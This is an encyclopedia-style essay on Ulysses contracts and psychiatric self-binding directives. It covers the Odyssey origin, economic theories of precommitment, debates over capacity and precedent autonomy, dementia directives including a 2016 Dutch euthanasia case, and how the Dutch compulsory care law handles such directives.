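# Ulysses contracts: authorising others in advance to override your later refusal

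## What a Ulysses contract is

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person tells others to override his or her later refusal. Most writing about it concerns psychiatry, where someone with an episodic illness asks, while well, for compulsory treatment in the next episode. The arrangement is closer to a standing instruction than a contract, since the other side may promise nothing in return.

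### The order at the mast

The name comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. In Samuel Butler's 1900 translation, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) learns from the goddess Circe that his ship must pass the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it, so he tells his men to tie him upright to the mast and, if he begs them to free him, to bind him "more tightly still". He plugs their ears with wax. When the singing starts, he signals by frowning that they should free him, but they row faster, and two of them add stronger ropes. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

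Odysseus gives his order while he is thinking clearly. He foresees a specific disturbance, the song, which will make him want something he now knows would kill him. When he later gives a contradictory order, the crew ignores it and keeps obeying the first. They untie him once the song is over.

A modern Ulysses contract needs all of these parts, which are easier to supply in Homer's story. Nobody on the ship has to judge whether Odysseus is in his right mind, because the ship's position settles the matter. The wax keeps the men from hearing the song and his arguments. They also know why they are doing this, because Odysseus first decides to tell them about Circe's instructions, since, as the Dickinson College Commentaries point out, they will all escape or die together. His order does not mention release, and it hardly needs to, since the men can see when the ship has passed the island. Doctors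 have no comparable external sign, so they have to judge the patient's state of mind. Spellecy's dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002) finds that the modern versions differ from Homer's in ways that need a further justification.

### From saving money to psychiatry

Economists used the story before psychiatrists did. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) opens with Odysseus's order and goes on to discuss consumers who break their own plans. Strotz's consumer spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives each future pleasure a weight, λ(t), that depends on its delay, t. Strotz showed that λ(t) must equal kᵗ for the consumer to confirm his original plan whenever he reconsiders it, so each further year of delay must cut the weight by the same proportion. With any other pattern, today's best plan will generally stop being the best one later, even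 if everything turns out as he expected. A consumer who notices this about himself can use what Strotz called the strategy of precommitment, either closing off some of his later options or arranging a penalty for breaking his plan.

In 1956 Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, described how binding oneself can influence an opponent. A general who burns the bridges behind his army gives up retreat so that the enemy will believe he means to fight. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) then made the myth the model for a general theory of how people who know they are imperfectly rational protect their plans against their own lapses. Elster also applied the theory to constitutions.

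Much precommitment, however, involves no physical restraint like Ulysses' mast. One of Elster's examples is a smoker who tells her friends that she is quitting, so that a relapse will embarrass her. Her friends won't physically stop her from smoking, whereas a Ulysses contract in psychiatry requires other people to use force, if necessary, on someone who is refusing. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, think that comparisons with weakness of will mislead for another reason too. Someone who opens a Christmas savings account with a penalty for early withdrawal wants both to save and to spend, and can still reason with himself. The Sirens are a better comparison on that point, because a person in a manic episode may have lost touch with the values he would need to reason with himself.

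It is not quite clear when psychiatry took up the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, date its promotion to the 1970s, while Gergel and Owen put the first discussions in the early 1980s. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in their systematic review *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, found no article earlier than 1981. That year, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser published her analysis of the "voluntary commitment contract", under which a patient agrees in advance to be committed later. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, count her among the early critics who doubted that earlier consent could be absolutely binding once the patient resists.

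A year later the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz took the opposite approach. Szasz (1982), in *The psychiatric will*, proposed a document that would protect people, according to its subtitle, against both "psychosis" and psychiatry. According to Gergel (2022), in *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions*, Szasz chiefly wanted to help people avoid involuntary treatment, but he also allowed for those who dread psychosis and would rather have treatment forced on them. In a later essay, *The case against psychiatric coercion*, Szasz objects equally to the state imposing psychiatry on anyone, whether or not it does them good, and to the state interfering in agreements between consenting adults. On that principle, patients may either forbid treatment in advance or order it.

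### Anna

Anna is an invented but realistic patient with bipolar disorder, an illness in which episodes of mania, and usually of depression, are separated by long periods of good health. Mania typically brings relentless energy and elation, little need for sleep, and a loss of doubt and inhibition. Anna has twice spent her savings and lost a job during manic episodes. She is well now, and she wants the hospital to admit her early in her next manic episode, even if she objects.

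Gergel and Owen describe a real man, P, in much the same position. He is 48, used to work as an electrician and has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. His family recognises the early signs and often reports them, but at that stage P resists treatment and seems to be in control. Doctors therefore typically judge that he falls below the threshold for compulsory treatment, and when they do act, it is late. Although P hates compulsory treatment, for three years he has asked to receive it as soon as the first signs appear. He can list these signs: fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.

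### Why a competent patient may say no

Anna's request conflicts with a rule that protects patients in general. Doctors ordinarily need a patient's informed consent before treating her, which means that she has enough information about the treatment, chooses freely and has decision-making capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice. Assessors judge capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, so a patient may be able to choose a solicitor but unable this week to decide about going into hospital.

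A psychiatric diagnosis does not settle whether someone has the capacity to decide about treatment. Lundahl and colleagues cite the MacArthur Treatment Competency Study, a large American study from the 1990s in which most patients with schizophrenia or depression were competent to make that decision. By contrast, Gergel and Owen report a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment, though they add that patients often regain it in about a month. Mania usually impairs insight and appreciation rather than intellect, so a patient can follow a description of mania and its risks without seeing that it applies to her. In P's words, "everything seems so real you think that you are well". The 97% figure comes from people already ill enough to be admitted, so it is weak evidence about the first days of an episode, which is when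 Anna wants the hospital to act.

A patient who has capacity may refuse treatment, even when her doctors' advice is better than her own judgement. Gergel and Owen treat this as a principle that no directive may violate, and Lundahl and colleagues call taking away a competent person's freedom "serious disrespect" of her autonomy and dignity. Mental health laws make exceptions, mostly on grounds of risk, but P complains that he qualifies for the exception too late.

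The rule makes sense once one separates knowing better from having the right to command. A financial adviser may be right that her client should sell his shares, but she isn't allowed to sell them until he tells her to. Her knowledge only gives him a reason to listen. Quenum (2026), in *Whose voice is heard?*, draws this distinction between epistemic authority, which concerns whose knowledge deserves recognition, and deontic authority, the power to validate or override what someone prefers. Quenum focuses mainly on the epistemic authority of patients, whose knowledge of their own illness clinicians tend to discount. Anna has some of this authority because she has lived through two episodes.

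Now suppose the client leaves an instruction to sell if the price falls below ten pounds, whatever he says on the day. The adviser who then sells over his protests can say that she is acting on his authority. Defenders of Ulysses contracts make the same claim for the doctor who admits a protesting Anna. In their view, Anna's own order justifies the override, not the doctor's superior knowledge of mania. Similarly, in Homer's story, the men tied Odysseus up because he told them to, even though Circe knew far more about the Sirens than anyone on board and, in the verse translation in Standard Ebooks' *Book 12*, was the first to suggest the extra ropes.

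One can test the claim by imagining two patients with the same symptoms and prognosis, about whom the doctor knows equally much, but only one of whom has signed a Ulysses contract. If the doctor may admit both against their will, the signature makes no difference and the override rests on medical judgement. If he may admit only the patient who signed, her advance order is what justifies the override.

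Expertise still has a role. Gergel and Owen would let a patient bind herself only to treatment that a suitable clinician recommends, and a professional has to assess her capacity. Anna also has less authority over a hospital than Odysseus had over his men, who owed him obedience as their captain. She can at most give the hospital a permission it would otherwise lack, and the central dispute is whether that permission still holds when she later refuses.

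### Three documents

Most patients who plan for a crisis do so without authorising anyone to override them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study with stakeholders and researchers in Germany, distinguishes three documents by who signs them and what happens when the patient later refuses.

| Document | Who signs | Advance consent to compulsion? | Can the patient revoke it in the crisis? |
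| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard psychiatric advance directive | The patient, who can do it alone | No | Usually |
| Joint crisis plan | The patient and a member of the treatment team | Usually not | Usually |
| Self-binding directive | The patient and a member of the treatment team | Yes | No |

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states what care she wants or refuses in a future crisis. Anna could use one to ask for a drug that has helped her before, to rule out another, or to name someone to speak for her. In England and Wales, such a written statement is called an advance choice document. A joint crisis plan has similar content, but the patient and the care team agree on it together. Quenum notes that the original design included a neutral third party, but that the patient now often works out the plan directly with a clinician, typically a nurse. Some authors count joint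 crisis plans as a kind of advance directive, while others treat them as separate.

A self-binding directive is the psychiatric form of the Ulysses contract. Stephenson and colleagues compared the definitions in 50 articles and found four recurring elements: it is an advance decision-making document; the patient uses it to request treatment in a future crisis; she instructs clinicians to override her refusal and arrange involuntary treatment; and she cannot revoke it during that crisis. Few of the definitions contain only one of these elements. The directive also differs in aim from other advance planning, because the patient is asking for a compulsory admission, which researchers who run trials of crisis plans usually hope to prevent.

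### Which refusals it overrides

The four elements do not specify whether the directive applies to a patient who still has capacity. Suppose Anna has signed one and is now sleeping three hours a night, talking fast and planning to put her savings into a stranger's restaurant. Her team offers her a hospital bed, and she refuses.

If her directive is capacity-sensitive, it covers only refusals she makes without decision-making capacity, so the team has to assess her. They admit her if she can no longer weigh the risks; otherwise, her refusal stands and she can cancel the directive on the spot. A capacity-insensitive directive also covers refusals she makes with capacity, so the team admits her once the signs she wrote down appear, whatever an assessment would have found.

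Writers disagree about which of these a Ulysses contract is, and Stephenson and colleagues found that many definitions do not specify which. Gallagher, whom Gergel and Owen quote, thinks the whole point is that the patient cannot revoke the contract even while competent. Gergel and Owen propose a capacity-sensitive directive instead. The patient's list of warning signs prompts an assessment of capacity and helps the assessor reach a judgement, but it never authorises force without that assessment.

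Neither a capacity-sensitive nor a capacity-insensitive directive fits Anna's wish comfortably. She wants to be admitted early in an episode, when she is most likely still to have capacity. Her own list of signs might help an assessor detect her loss of capacity sooner, as Gergel and Owen hope. Otherwise, a capacity-sensitive directive could leave her at home until the savings have gone. A capacity-insensitive one would get her into hospital in time, but by taking away the right to refuse that other competent patients keep.

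## Whether an earlier decision can outrank a present refusal

Suppose Anna has signed a capacity-sensitive directive. Her mania is well past its first days, and a doctor has found that she can no longer weigh the risks of staying at home. She refuses to go into hospital, loudly and with reasons. Her refusal still counts for something, because although she has lost the capacity to decide, she still wants things and will mind when two nurses take her by the arms. Anyone who holds her to the directive has to explain why her earlier decision should outrank that refusal.

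### Arguments for holding her to the directive

The most familiar argument appeals to precedent autonomy, the idea that a decision a person makes while competent should still apply when she can no longer decide competently.

1. Doctors must respect what a competent patient decides about her own treatment.
2. Such a decision can concern the future, including a time when she will no longer be competent.
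3. Losing capacity does not cancel the decision, and a refusal made without capacity cannot replace it.
4. So doctors should follow the earlier decision.

Agnieszka Jaworska calls this kind of reasoning the orthodox view in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. On that view, whoever decides for an incompetent patient should follow her directive if she left one. If she didn't, they should work out what she would have chosen, and ask what would be best for her only if they know too little to do that.

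Step 3 is the doubtful one. Lawyers first developed advance directives for patients who lose consciousness, for example in a persistent vegetative state. Such a patient has no new interests that could conflict with her old ones and, unlike Anna, she doesn't protest. The philosopher John Davis asked in *The Concept of Precedent Autonomy* (2002) whether respect for autonomy extends to a patient's earlier preferences. In *Precedent autonomy and subsequent consent* (2004), he argued that the preferences we respect need not always be current ones, and compared this to celebrating an event long after it happened. If he is right, Anna's old wish does not lapse merely because she no longer has it, but that alone does not show that it outranks her new one.

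In *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*, Van Willigenburg and Delaere (2005) argue that these contracts protect a patient's authenticity, by which they mean the guidance she gets from her "deepest identity conferring concerns". They think the usual defence, that a contract strengthens a patient's self-government, appeals to the wrong kind of autonomy.

1. A choice deserves respect because it expresses the concerns that make the person who she is.
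2. A refusal made in mania may go against those concerns.
3. The directive, which she wrote while well, expresses them.
4. So following the directive respects her more than following the refusal would.

*Binding the Self* (2023), an article in the journal *Ethics*, presents a stricter view than precedent autonomy. On this view, a person has authority to bind herself only insofar as her earlier will expresses, better than her later will does, the values that can still be attributed to her at the later time. Her authority therefore depends on comparing the two wills at the time of the override, whereas precedent autonomy mainly requires that she was competent when she signed.

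The two arguments can lead to different conclusions. Suppose Anna signs shortly after losing her job, competent but ashamed, and asks for a much longer admission than she would otherwise want. Stephenson and colleagues found a similar worry in the literature, that patients might commit themselves to treatment because they have absorbed the stigma of their illness. A defender of precedent autonomy would have to honour Anna's request. Someone who cares about authenticity could doubt that it expresses her deepest concerns.

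Other writers accept that the doctors are being paternalistic but think this kind of paternalism is justified. Soft paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good when she lacks the capacity to make it, and hard paternalism means doing so when she has that capacity.

1. Soft paternalism is permissible.
2. Anna refuses without capacity.
3. While well, she told the doctors which harms to prevent and how.
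4. So they may override her refusal, and in doing so they act on her own idea of her good.

However, the first two premises already justify overriding any patient who refuses without capacity, if it is for her good, whether or not she has signed anything. On that reasoning, Anna's signature is only evidence about her interests and adds no authority. Some writers therefore call the override self-paternalism and hold that it is acceptable because the patient herself guides it. This version gives the signature a real role, but only by assuming, as the argument about precedent autonomy does, that the earlier Anna may give orders about the later one.

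### Objections and replies

That assumption seems weakest if the two Annas are not the same person. Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through memory, intention and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. If mania or dementia breaks enough of these links, the directive starts to resemble one person's order about another person's body. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* makes a related argument against Jeff McMahan, who bases a directive's authority on the relations that give us reason to care about our own future. A patient with dementia is at best weakly connected to the person who signed, so on McMahan's own premises the directive should have correspondingly less authority.

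In a well-known reply, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that brain damage severe enough to end the earlier person would also leave nobody in her place with the full standing of a person, so the directive would not subject anyone else to a stranger's will. This argument suits very late dementia but doesn't help much with mania, because Anna is obviously a person when she is manic. Jennifer Radden discussed Buchanan and Brock's views on psychiatric directives in a 1992 article, one of 15 that Stephenson and colleagues list as raising the difficulty of ranking a past self above a present one.

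A simpler reply in Anna's case is that she remains the same person during an episode. She still remembers her sister, her address and her bank balance, and when she is well a few weeks later she will have to pay whatever she owes. If the manic Anna were someone else, the recovered Anna could tell the restaurant owner that a stranger had promised him the money, and nobody would accept that. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) argues that even if profound dementia can end a person's identity, many patients who have lost some former value keep so much memory and personality that they are clearly still themselves. It remains to be decided how much weight their former values deserve.

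It may also be unclear which of Anna's wishes are authentic. Stephenson and colleagues record the complaint that admission would deprive patients of the benefits of mania. Perhaps Anna's caution with money when she is well comes from medication and an anxious family, and her generosity when manic reflects what she really wants.

Searching for a true self is unlikely to settle this, but it is often unnecessary. If Anna, while manic, still wants to keep her savings but refuses admission because she is sure the restaurant will make her rich, she and her doctors disagree about the facts, and the directive serves values she still holds. The case is harder if she says she never cared about money. Even then, the doctors have some evidence, because she has been ill and recovered twice. They have good reason to attribute the older value to her if she said the same thing during each episode and took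 it back each time she recovered, but not if she kept saying it after recovering.

A different objection is that Anna's consent ended when she said no. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, discusses Jessica, who told her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she couldn't jump. Later that day, on the edge, she repeatedly told him not to. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun thinks he still wronged her, because people must always be able to withdraw consent to what others do to their bodies. The standards for giving consent should be high, because it permits what would otherwise be a serious wrong. Holding back after someone has consented is not a comparable wrong, so the standards for withdrawing consent should be low, and a person may meet them even when she is overwhelmed by emotion.

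Sun argues against Tom Dougherty, who agrees that a present refusal normally beats earlier consent but makes an exception when the person is "out of her mind". For example, Dougherty would let a surgeon continue when a patient who agreed to surgery without anaesthetic begs, in pain and terror, for the surgeon to stop. Sun disagrees, and compares the case of someone who agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and then is too afraid to continue. Sun argues that a partner who carries on has raped her, and that her being out of her mind with fear makes it worse.

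Sun is surely right about Jessica, but her case differs from Anna's. Jessica understands what she is refusing, while Anna, on the doctor's finding, can't see that she is ill. Jessica would only have missed a rope swing if she had been left on the cliff, whereas Anna may lose the things she asked the hospital to protect if it withholds treatment. Sun's asymmetry is less convincing when holding back does serious harm. If Sun's argument succeeds, doctors would have to justify treating Anna on grounds of risk, as they already can for some patients who have never consented. They could not say that she had authorised the treatment, which would be a heavy loss for defenders of Ulysses contracts, because their whole case is that she did.

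Finally, a person may change her mind before she becomes ill. Suppose Anna decides in April that she would rather risk another episode than go back to that ward, puts off telling anyone, and becomes manic in May. Her refusal in May is sincere and considered, but it sounds just like the refusal her directive predicted. Stephenson and colleagues found this problem in only one article, which seems low given how hard it is to answer. Anna can cancel a capacity-sensitive directive whenever she has capacity, so the problem is limited to changes of mind she never reported. The doctors can also ask about her reasons. Franklin-Hall distinguishes revising a value from merely losing it: a person has revised it only if she can still understand what she used to value and why. Although he is writing about well-being in dementia, not the right to refuse, the distinction is useful here. If Anna can explain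 why she wrote the directive and what has changed since, her doctors should seriously consider that she may have changed her mind and reassess whether she lacks capacity.

### Dementia as the harder test

Dougherty also imagines "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but gives him a permanent wish to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks the crew would then have to untie him. Dementia is permanent, like the effect of this song, but it also damages reason, as the ordinary Sirens' song does. This is partly why philosophers disagree about it so much.

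The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a typical example. A woman who lives by her intellect regards life with dementia as degrading, and writes that she does not want anyone to prolong her life if she develops it. Once she has dementia, she stops caring about her intellect, likes gardening and music, and seems to want to go on living.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that others should follow the earlier wishes of the woman in the garden. He distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, in what makes a life genuinely better, such as achievement, close relationships or living up to an ideal. Franklin-Hall explains that Dworkin thought critical interests depend partly on a person's own convictions, since value "cannot be poured into a life from the outside". On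 this view, we normally go by a person's present convictions, but once she has lost a sense of her life as a whole, we must go by the last ones she had. The woman has pleasures but forms no new critical interests, so her earlier interest in not ending her life this way still stands and takes priority over her pleasures.

Dworkin thought an earlier decision could outrank a present refusal only if the patient had lost the general ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". A patient may lack the capacity to make a complex medical decision and still clearly have this ability. So his argument does not apply directly to Anna, whose incapacity may concern one decision and last a month.

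Rebecca Dresser, who had earlier analysed voluntary commitment contracts, took the opposite side. She argues that an incompetent patient's interests depend on the physical and mental capacities he has now. Dignity and privacy matter to most competent people, but Dresser called it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients with severe impairments. On this view, the woman in the garden can no longer care about her intellect, so its loss cannot harm her, and whoever decides for her should let her live.

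Franklin-Hall tests both positions on less dramatic cases. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, is content in a care home where he walks around half undressed. The staff leave him alone because he doesn't seem to mind. His children are uneasy because they know he used to think privacy essential to a dignified life. If Dresser is right and he can no longer care about privacy, they have no reason to be upset on his behalf. Most people would probably share the children's unease, which counts against Dresser's view, although some of that unease may be embarrassment.

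Jaworska objects that Dworkin's threshold combines two abilities that dementia can separate, the ability to value things and the ability to act on one's values in a complicated world. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe that helping others is good and be able to say something about why, but be too confused to work out how to help anyone. Jaworska thinks that being able to value things in this way is enough to give the person's present values authority. The person needs no theory of their life as a whole, and others can supply the planning that the person can no longer do. In later work, Jaworska requires only the capacity to care about something.

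Her argument seems right about many patients in mid-stage dementia, but it makes Anna's case harder. Manic patients have plenty of values. Anna cares passionately about the restaurant and can explain at length why it is worthwhile. If being able to value were enough, her present wishes would govern and the hospital would have to let her go. Franklin-Hall avoids this by giving neither the past nor the present all the authority. An earlier value still counts, alongside present ones, unless the person has revised it in his sense. Mr Amato's old sense of privacy matters, and so does his pleasure in his new friends. Anna's savings matter too, even while she is captivated by the restaurant. Franklin-Hall does not say how to weigh these values against each other. He also sets aside the right to decide for oneself, so the hospital could use his theory to judge what is good for Anna but not to settle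 who may impose it.

### A Dutch doctor and her patient

In 2016 a geriatrician in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, relying on a directive the woman had written years before. Dutch law allows a doctor to perform euthanasia on such a request if the patient can no longer express her will and the case meets the other requirements, which include unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement.

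Buijsen describes the case in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. The woman was determined not to spend many years in a nursing home with dementia, as her mother had. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home but was "still somewhat competent". Later she changed this to "when I consider the time right". At home she often said that she wanted to die, but not now. After she moved to a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. When the geriatrician asked her whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that it was not yet that bad. Another doctor found her cheerful, although there was also evidence of severe distress.

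The geriatrician discussed the plan with the family and then secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee. The woman drew back when the drip went in. During the injection she woke and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave her the rest of the drug.

A euthanasia review committee found the directive too unclear and said that the doctor should have stopped. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, objecting that she had not tried to discuss her intention with the patient and had said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had told her no. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. But the criminal court acquitted her, holding that a doctor need not confirm the request with a patient who can no longer decide, because requiring this would make the directive pointless.

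The procurator general then asked the Supreme Court to clarify the law, and on 21 April 2020 the court upheld the acquittal and set aside the warning. According to the English summary of its judgment (Dutch Supreme Court, 2020), a doctor may interpret a directive using what else is known about the patient's intentions. The request must specifically cover advanced dementia. Even then, the doctor must not proceed if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she described. But the doctor may give medication beforehand if the patient could behave irrationally or unpredictably.

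So the court did not treat the woman's later words as a veto. According to guidance from the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, contrary signs from the time when a patient could still express her will may amount to withdrawing the request. Buijsen reports that, in the court's view, later statements no longer automatically do so. They can still show that she isn't suffering as she feared. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020), in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, conclude that patients who seem content cannot qualify at all. (Both receive funding from the NVVE, the Dutch right-to-die association.)

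On this reading, the law would spare the woman in the garden, contrary to Dworkin, because Dutch euthanasia law does not rest on autonomy alone. It grew out of the conflict between a doctor's duty to preserve life and her duty to relieve suffering (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*). A directive therefore permits euthanasia only if the patient is also suffering at the time, so the ruling supports precedent autonomy less than it first appears to. Buijsen thinks the court also failed to justify its reading, since it relied on parliamentary history and never mentioned the fundamental rights at stake.

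The secret sedative remains troubling even if the court was right. Odysseus's men could see the signals they ignored. Sedation makes it hard for a patient to show that the doctor has misread her, and a doctor who has resolved to continue whatever she says won't learn of any mistake from her either. Such cases are rare, though, as Buijsen counts only 14 that relied on a written directive among the 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia between 2012 and 2019.

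### What recovery adds

The woman in The Hague could never say afterwards whether the doctor had understood her, and because dementia does not lift, she could not have said so even if the doctor had left her alone. Anna's mania does lift, and within weeks or months she will be able to review what the hospital did, complain about it, and cancel or rewrite the directive before the next episode. If the doctors got it wrong, she will have lost some weeks of freedom and perhaps her trust in them, which is serious, but she will be able to tell them so.

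She also knows more about the condition she is writing for, because she has been manic twice and has seen the harm it did her. The Dutch patient had watched her mother live with dementia, but someone newly diagnosed has never experienced advanced dementia herself and may be wrong about how bad it will be.

Delaere (2010) draws a similar line in a thesis on personal identity, arguing that people are autonomous when they identify wholeheartedly with the story that makes them who they are. Delaere concludes that this account can justify Ulysses contracts but not advance directives in Alzheimer's disease. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, defends enforcing those directives as a general policy, on moral grounds and without a theory of identity. When the wording is vague, however, Barzun lets the patient's representative make a fresh judgement. One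 can accept this policy and still think that Anna's directive has more authority, since she repeatedly recovers and can confirm it when she is well.

### Whether later approval justifies the override

One could go further and say that Anna's later approval is what makes the override right. It is agreed that consent beforehand can make an intervention permissible, and Chwang argues in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that consent afterwards can too. According to Sun, Chwang thinks that consenting to an intervention is having the attitude of not minding it, and that it doesn't matter whether one adopts that attitude before or after. Davis's argument about preferences that are not current would also extend to future ones. If doctors may respect what Anna used to want, perhaps they may also respect what she is going to want.

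Anna's doctors have to act on Monday, but she won't approve of their decision for another six weeks, if she ever does, so they can only predict her approval. Suppose they admit two patients on equally good evidence, and only one is later grateful. If later gratitude justifies the override, they wronged only the second patient, although they had the same reasons for admitting both. It is more plausible that, given what the doctors knew at the time, either both admissions were justified or neither was. What they know on Monday can include an earlier directive.

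Another worry is that the treatment itself produces the approval. If a drug made patients pleased with whatever their doctors had done, every patient would approve, but their approval would not justify the treatment. Real treatment is not like that, but it does change how patients think, as it is meant to. Patients can also learn on the ward that agreeing they were ill is the way to go home.

Anna asked for admission before this episode, so this treatment cannot have created the wish. But she wrote the directive after two earlier episodes, and treatment for those may have shaped what she wrote. The doctors can't consult an Anna who has never been treated, but they can make her approval harder to produce artificially. Someone outside the treating team could ask her months after discharge, when she has nothing to gain by agreeing. That person must be prepared to hear that she hated the admission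 and wants to cancel the directive. If some patients do say that, the approval of the others means more. Anna's approval would then be good evidence that the directive expressed what she cares about, and a reason to rely on it next time, though it would not retroactively authorise the last admission.

### Two meanings of autonomy

People on both sides of these disputes claim to be defending autonomy. In the systematic review by Stephenson and colleagues, the most common reason for supporting self-binding directives was that they promote patients' autonomy, which appeared in 38 of the 50 articles, and the most common reason for opposing them was that they diminish it, which appeared in 26. The reviewers counted every reason an article mentioned, whether or not its author agreed with it, so these figures don't show how many authors held each view. At least 14 articles must have mentioned both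 reasons. Only seven of the 50 included empirical evidence.

The reviewers explain this by distinguishing two meanings of "autonomy". In one sense, a person is autonomous when she acts on her highest-order desires, her considered judgements or her long-term plans. In the other, which is closer to what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, she is autonomous when she can do what she wants at a given moment. Both sides can be right about Anna, because admitting her against her will stops her from leaving when she wants to but also helps her keep her job and savings, as she had planned.

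This removes the contradiction but doesn't decide which kind matters more. The reviewers leave that to the person considering signing, which is partly sensible. But an opponent will repeat the original objection that the signer has no right to choose for her later self.

They also suggest that capacity-sensitive directives can ease the concern about ranking past wishes above present ones. Restricting directives in this way plainly helps against objections modelled on Mill's rule against selling oneself into slavery, because those objections concern a person who can still decide. But the dispute over dementia suggests that the restriction is not enough, since Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska all wrote about patients who had lost capacity and still disagreed about which wishes should count. Anna's directive is easier to defend than a dementia patient's mainly because she will recover and can revoke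 it.

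## What the law will enforce

Whether a hospital may act on Anna's directive depends on where she lives. A Dutch judge can order the admission she asked for, but the order may not come in time. A hospital in Washington State can admit her without a judge, but must let her go if she tries to leave. Doctors in London may read her directive and then decide for themselves. In Berlin, the directive would protect her better if she had used it to refuse treatment.

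### What a Dutch patient signs

The Netherlands provided for self-binding directives in 2008 by amending the Bopz, its law on psychiatric admissions, which covered compulsion only in hospital. The Compulsory Mental Health Care Act (Wvggz) replaced the Bopz in January 2020 and allowed compulsory treatment at home as well. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, welcome that the new Act permits compulsion to restore a patient's autonomy as well as to prevent harm, but they are less happy with how it works. Legislators have amended it several times a year, and critics have called it a "bureaucratic monster".

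Articles 4:1 to 4:3 of the Act, which Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service, reproduces, govern the directive. Anyone aged sixteen or over may make one if she can reasonably judge her own interests in the matter, which is the Dutch test of capacity. An independent doctor, or another expert of a kind the minister has approved, must confirm this in writing. Anna would draft the directive with her care manager, the professional responsible for her treatment, and together they would have to set out:

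- the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm
- the care she agrees to, and the longest it may last
- the circumstances in which it must stop
- how long the directive remains valid
- which relatives or friends the team should contact.

A care plan goes with it. Anna and the care manager both sign, as does the medical director, a psychiatrist who is responsible for the institution's use of compulsion. The director then sends certified copies to the care provider and the public prosecutor, among others, so the prosecutor should have the document before any crisis.

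Anna may change or revoke the directive at any time, but article 4:3 applies the rules for signing to revocation too, so she would need a new statement that she has capacity and the same signatures. This prevents her from revoking it in the first excited days of an episode. But even when she is well, a change of mind like the one in April would not count until an independent doctor had examined her. The article leaves open what happens if her care manager thinks she is making a mistake and won't sign.

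### From the signature to the court order

Even a perfectly drafted directive does not yet allow anyone to take Anna to hospital. When she becomes manic, the normal procedure is as follows.

1. Her psychiatrist asks the public prosecutor to prepare a petition. Her sister can't ask the prosecutor directly, but she can report her concerns to the municipality, which has fourteen days to look into them.
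2. The prosecutor appoints a medical director and sends him the directive. The director informs Anna in writing, which starts a four-week time limit.
3. A psychiatrist who has not treated Anna for at least a year examines her and reports whether her disorder is leading to serious harm.
4. The care manager draws up a care plan, and the medical director checks it against the Act.
5. Within the four weeks, the prosecutor decides whether Anna meets the criteria for compulsory care. If she does, he petitions a civil judge and attaches the directive.
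6. The judge hears Anna and her lawyer and must rule within three working days.

The order takes effect immediately, Anna cannot appeal against it, and a first order lasts six months at most.

The judge applies the same criteria as he would to a patient who had signed nothing. Anna's disorder must be leading to serious harm, voluntary care must be impossible, and compulsion must be proportionate, likely to work and the least burdensome option. The Act defines serious harm broadly enough to include a considerable risk of serious financial damage or of social ruin, so Anna's savings and her job both count.

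The two patients described earlier had the same symptoms, but only one had signed a directive. Under Dutch law, the judge may send both to hospital or neither, depending on whether they meet the criteria. Signing shortens the judge's deadline and gives everyone who has to decide the patient's own account of what she fears. This may well decide a close case. The directive is therefore strong evidence, but not quite the order that defenders of Ulysses contracts have in mind.

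The judge can also depart from the directive by authorising different care. Anna may be able to override it herself. According to Nauta and Meynen, a competent patient's wishes prevail unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. If Anna still has capacity and only her own savings are at stake, her refusal would seem to stand. In such cases, the force of the Dutch directive depends in effect on the patient's capacity, although articles 4:1 to 4:3 require a finding of capacity only for signing and revoking it.

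### Too slow for a crisis

Scholten, van Melle and Widdershoven analysed the new Act in *Self-binding directives under the new Dutch Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care* (2021) and proposed reforming it. Their main practical complaint is that the procedure takes too long for the crisis it is meant to address. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) reports that it could take more than four weeks.

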